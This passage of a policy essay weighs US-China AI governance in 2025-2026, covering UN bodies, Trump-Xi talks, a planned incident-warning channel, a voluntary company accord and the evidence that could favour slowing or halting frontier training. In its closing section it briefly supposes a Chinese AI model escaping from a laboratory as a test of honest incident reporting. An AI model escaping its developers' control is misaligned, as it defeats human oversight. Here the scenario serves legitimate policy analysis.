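Their policies moved further apart in 2025. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. In July the United States published a plan to win the AI race. Days later China released a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg, who describe these events, see the proposed organisation as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes and believe it would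 let Beijing set the rules. China's offer, as they report it, covered cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, but no limit on training.

The UN General Assembly took a third approach in August 2025, creating a 40-member scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI or can impose limits. They could still help with a problem Leicht identifies, that governments disagree widely about how important AI is. In September 2025, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies.

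The United States has been more willing to deal directly with China. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to Kelly and colleagues, they reached no formal AI agreement, but the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' official accounts. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange by November, while the Chinese text refers to AI and schedules it in November.

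"Super intelligence" in the American text is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the far more capable future system that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's version of the agreement did not use it. The difference hardly matters for a telephone line, but negotiators would need much more precise shared terms for a compute threshold.

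The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models. That exchange could help prepare for a later limit, since each side would learn how the other measures dangerous capabilities.

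Much about the incident channel was still undecided in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents with its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government could decide that its embarrassing accidents did not qualify.

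At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei said the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A company could withdraw without breaking a law, and the accord does not bind Chinese companies.

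Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

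That would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But this account comes from one American official in a television interview. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it could cover an officer who approves targets within seconds. An agreed text would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips are straining relations between the United States and China. American policy combines a little preparation with a good deal of what Dodge and Hochberg recommend. The United States keeps chips from China and encourages its own companies to advance, but it also talks to Beijing about accidents. China asks for more coordination but has not shown what limits on its own companies it would accept.

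### Facts that could change the answer

Evidence about the pace of AI development matters most to people who want to wait. Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, but he competes in the industry he is describing. If independent evaluators inside several companies found that the time between generations of models was getting much shorter, waiting for a crisis would be very hard to defend. If the acceleration faded, governments would have more time to prepare, and a halt would be less urgent.

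The incident channel could be a low-stakes test of Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China will ignore any inconvenient agreement. The claim would look weaker if Beijing promptly warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped from a laboratory, and stronger if American intelligence discovered the escape first. One honest warning would not prove that China would obey a limit on training, because reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a capability.

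Joint trials of monitoring equipment would be better evidence. If American and Chinese engineers could confirm the size of a training run in a test facility without revealing the model or the data, people who now favour preparation would have good reason to support a limit, at least on the largest runs. If repeated trials failed, rules about how states use AI would look more promising than limits on building it.

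Safety research could shift opinion toward either pacing or a long halt. Amodei's plan assumes that a year or two of extra work would make stronger models much safer. If dangerous behaviour became rare and outside testers could not bring it back, a halt lasting decades would be hard to justify. But if each new generation of models showed the same faults despite slower development, pacing would not be enough, and Scher and colleagues' case for a long halt would be much stronger.

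The value of the American lead also depends on what AI can do in war. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection on the AGI race, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. If he is right, the country ahead gains less by racing, and the country behind has less to fear from a limit that keeps it there. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so Fearon's argument would make agreement easier only if both governments accepted it.

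A binding American law could weaken Leicht's point about the lack of interest in international rules. Once American companies had to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, they and their government would have a strong reason to want the same rule in China. If Congress rejected even domestic speed limits, an international limit would be very unlikely without a crisis, and the most useful work would be preparing short agreements for leaders to adopt when a crisis came.
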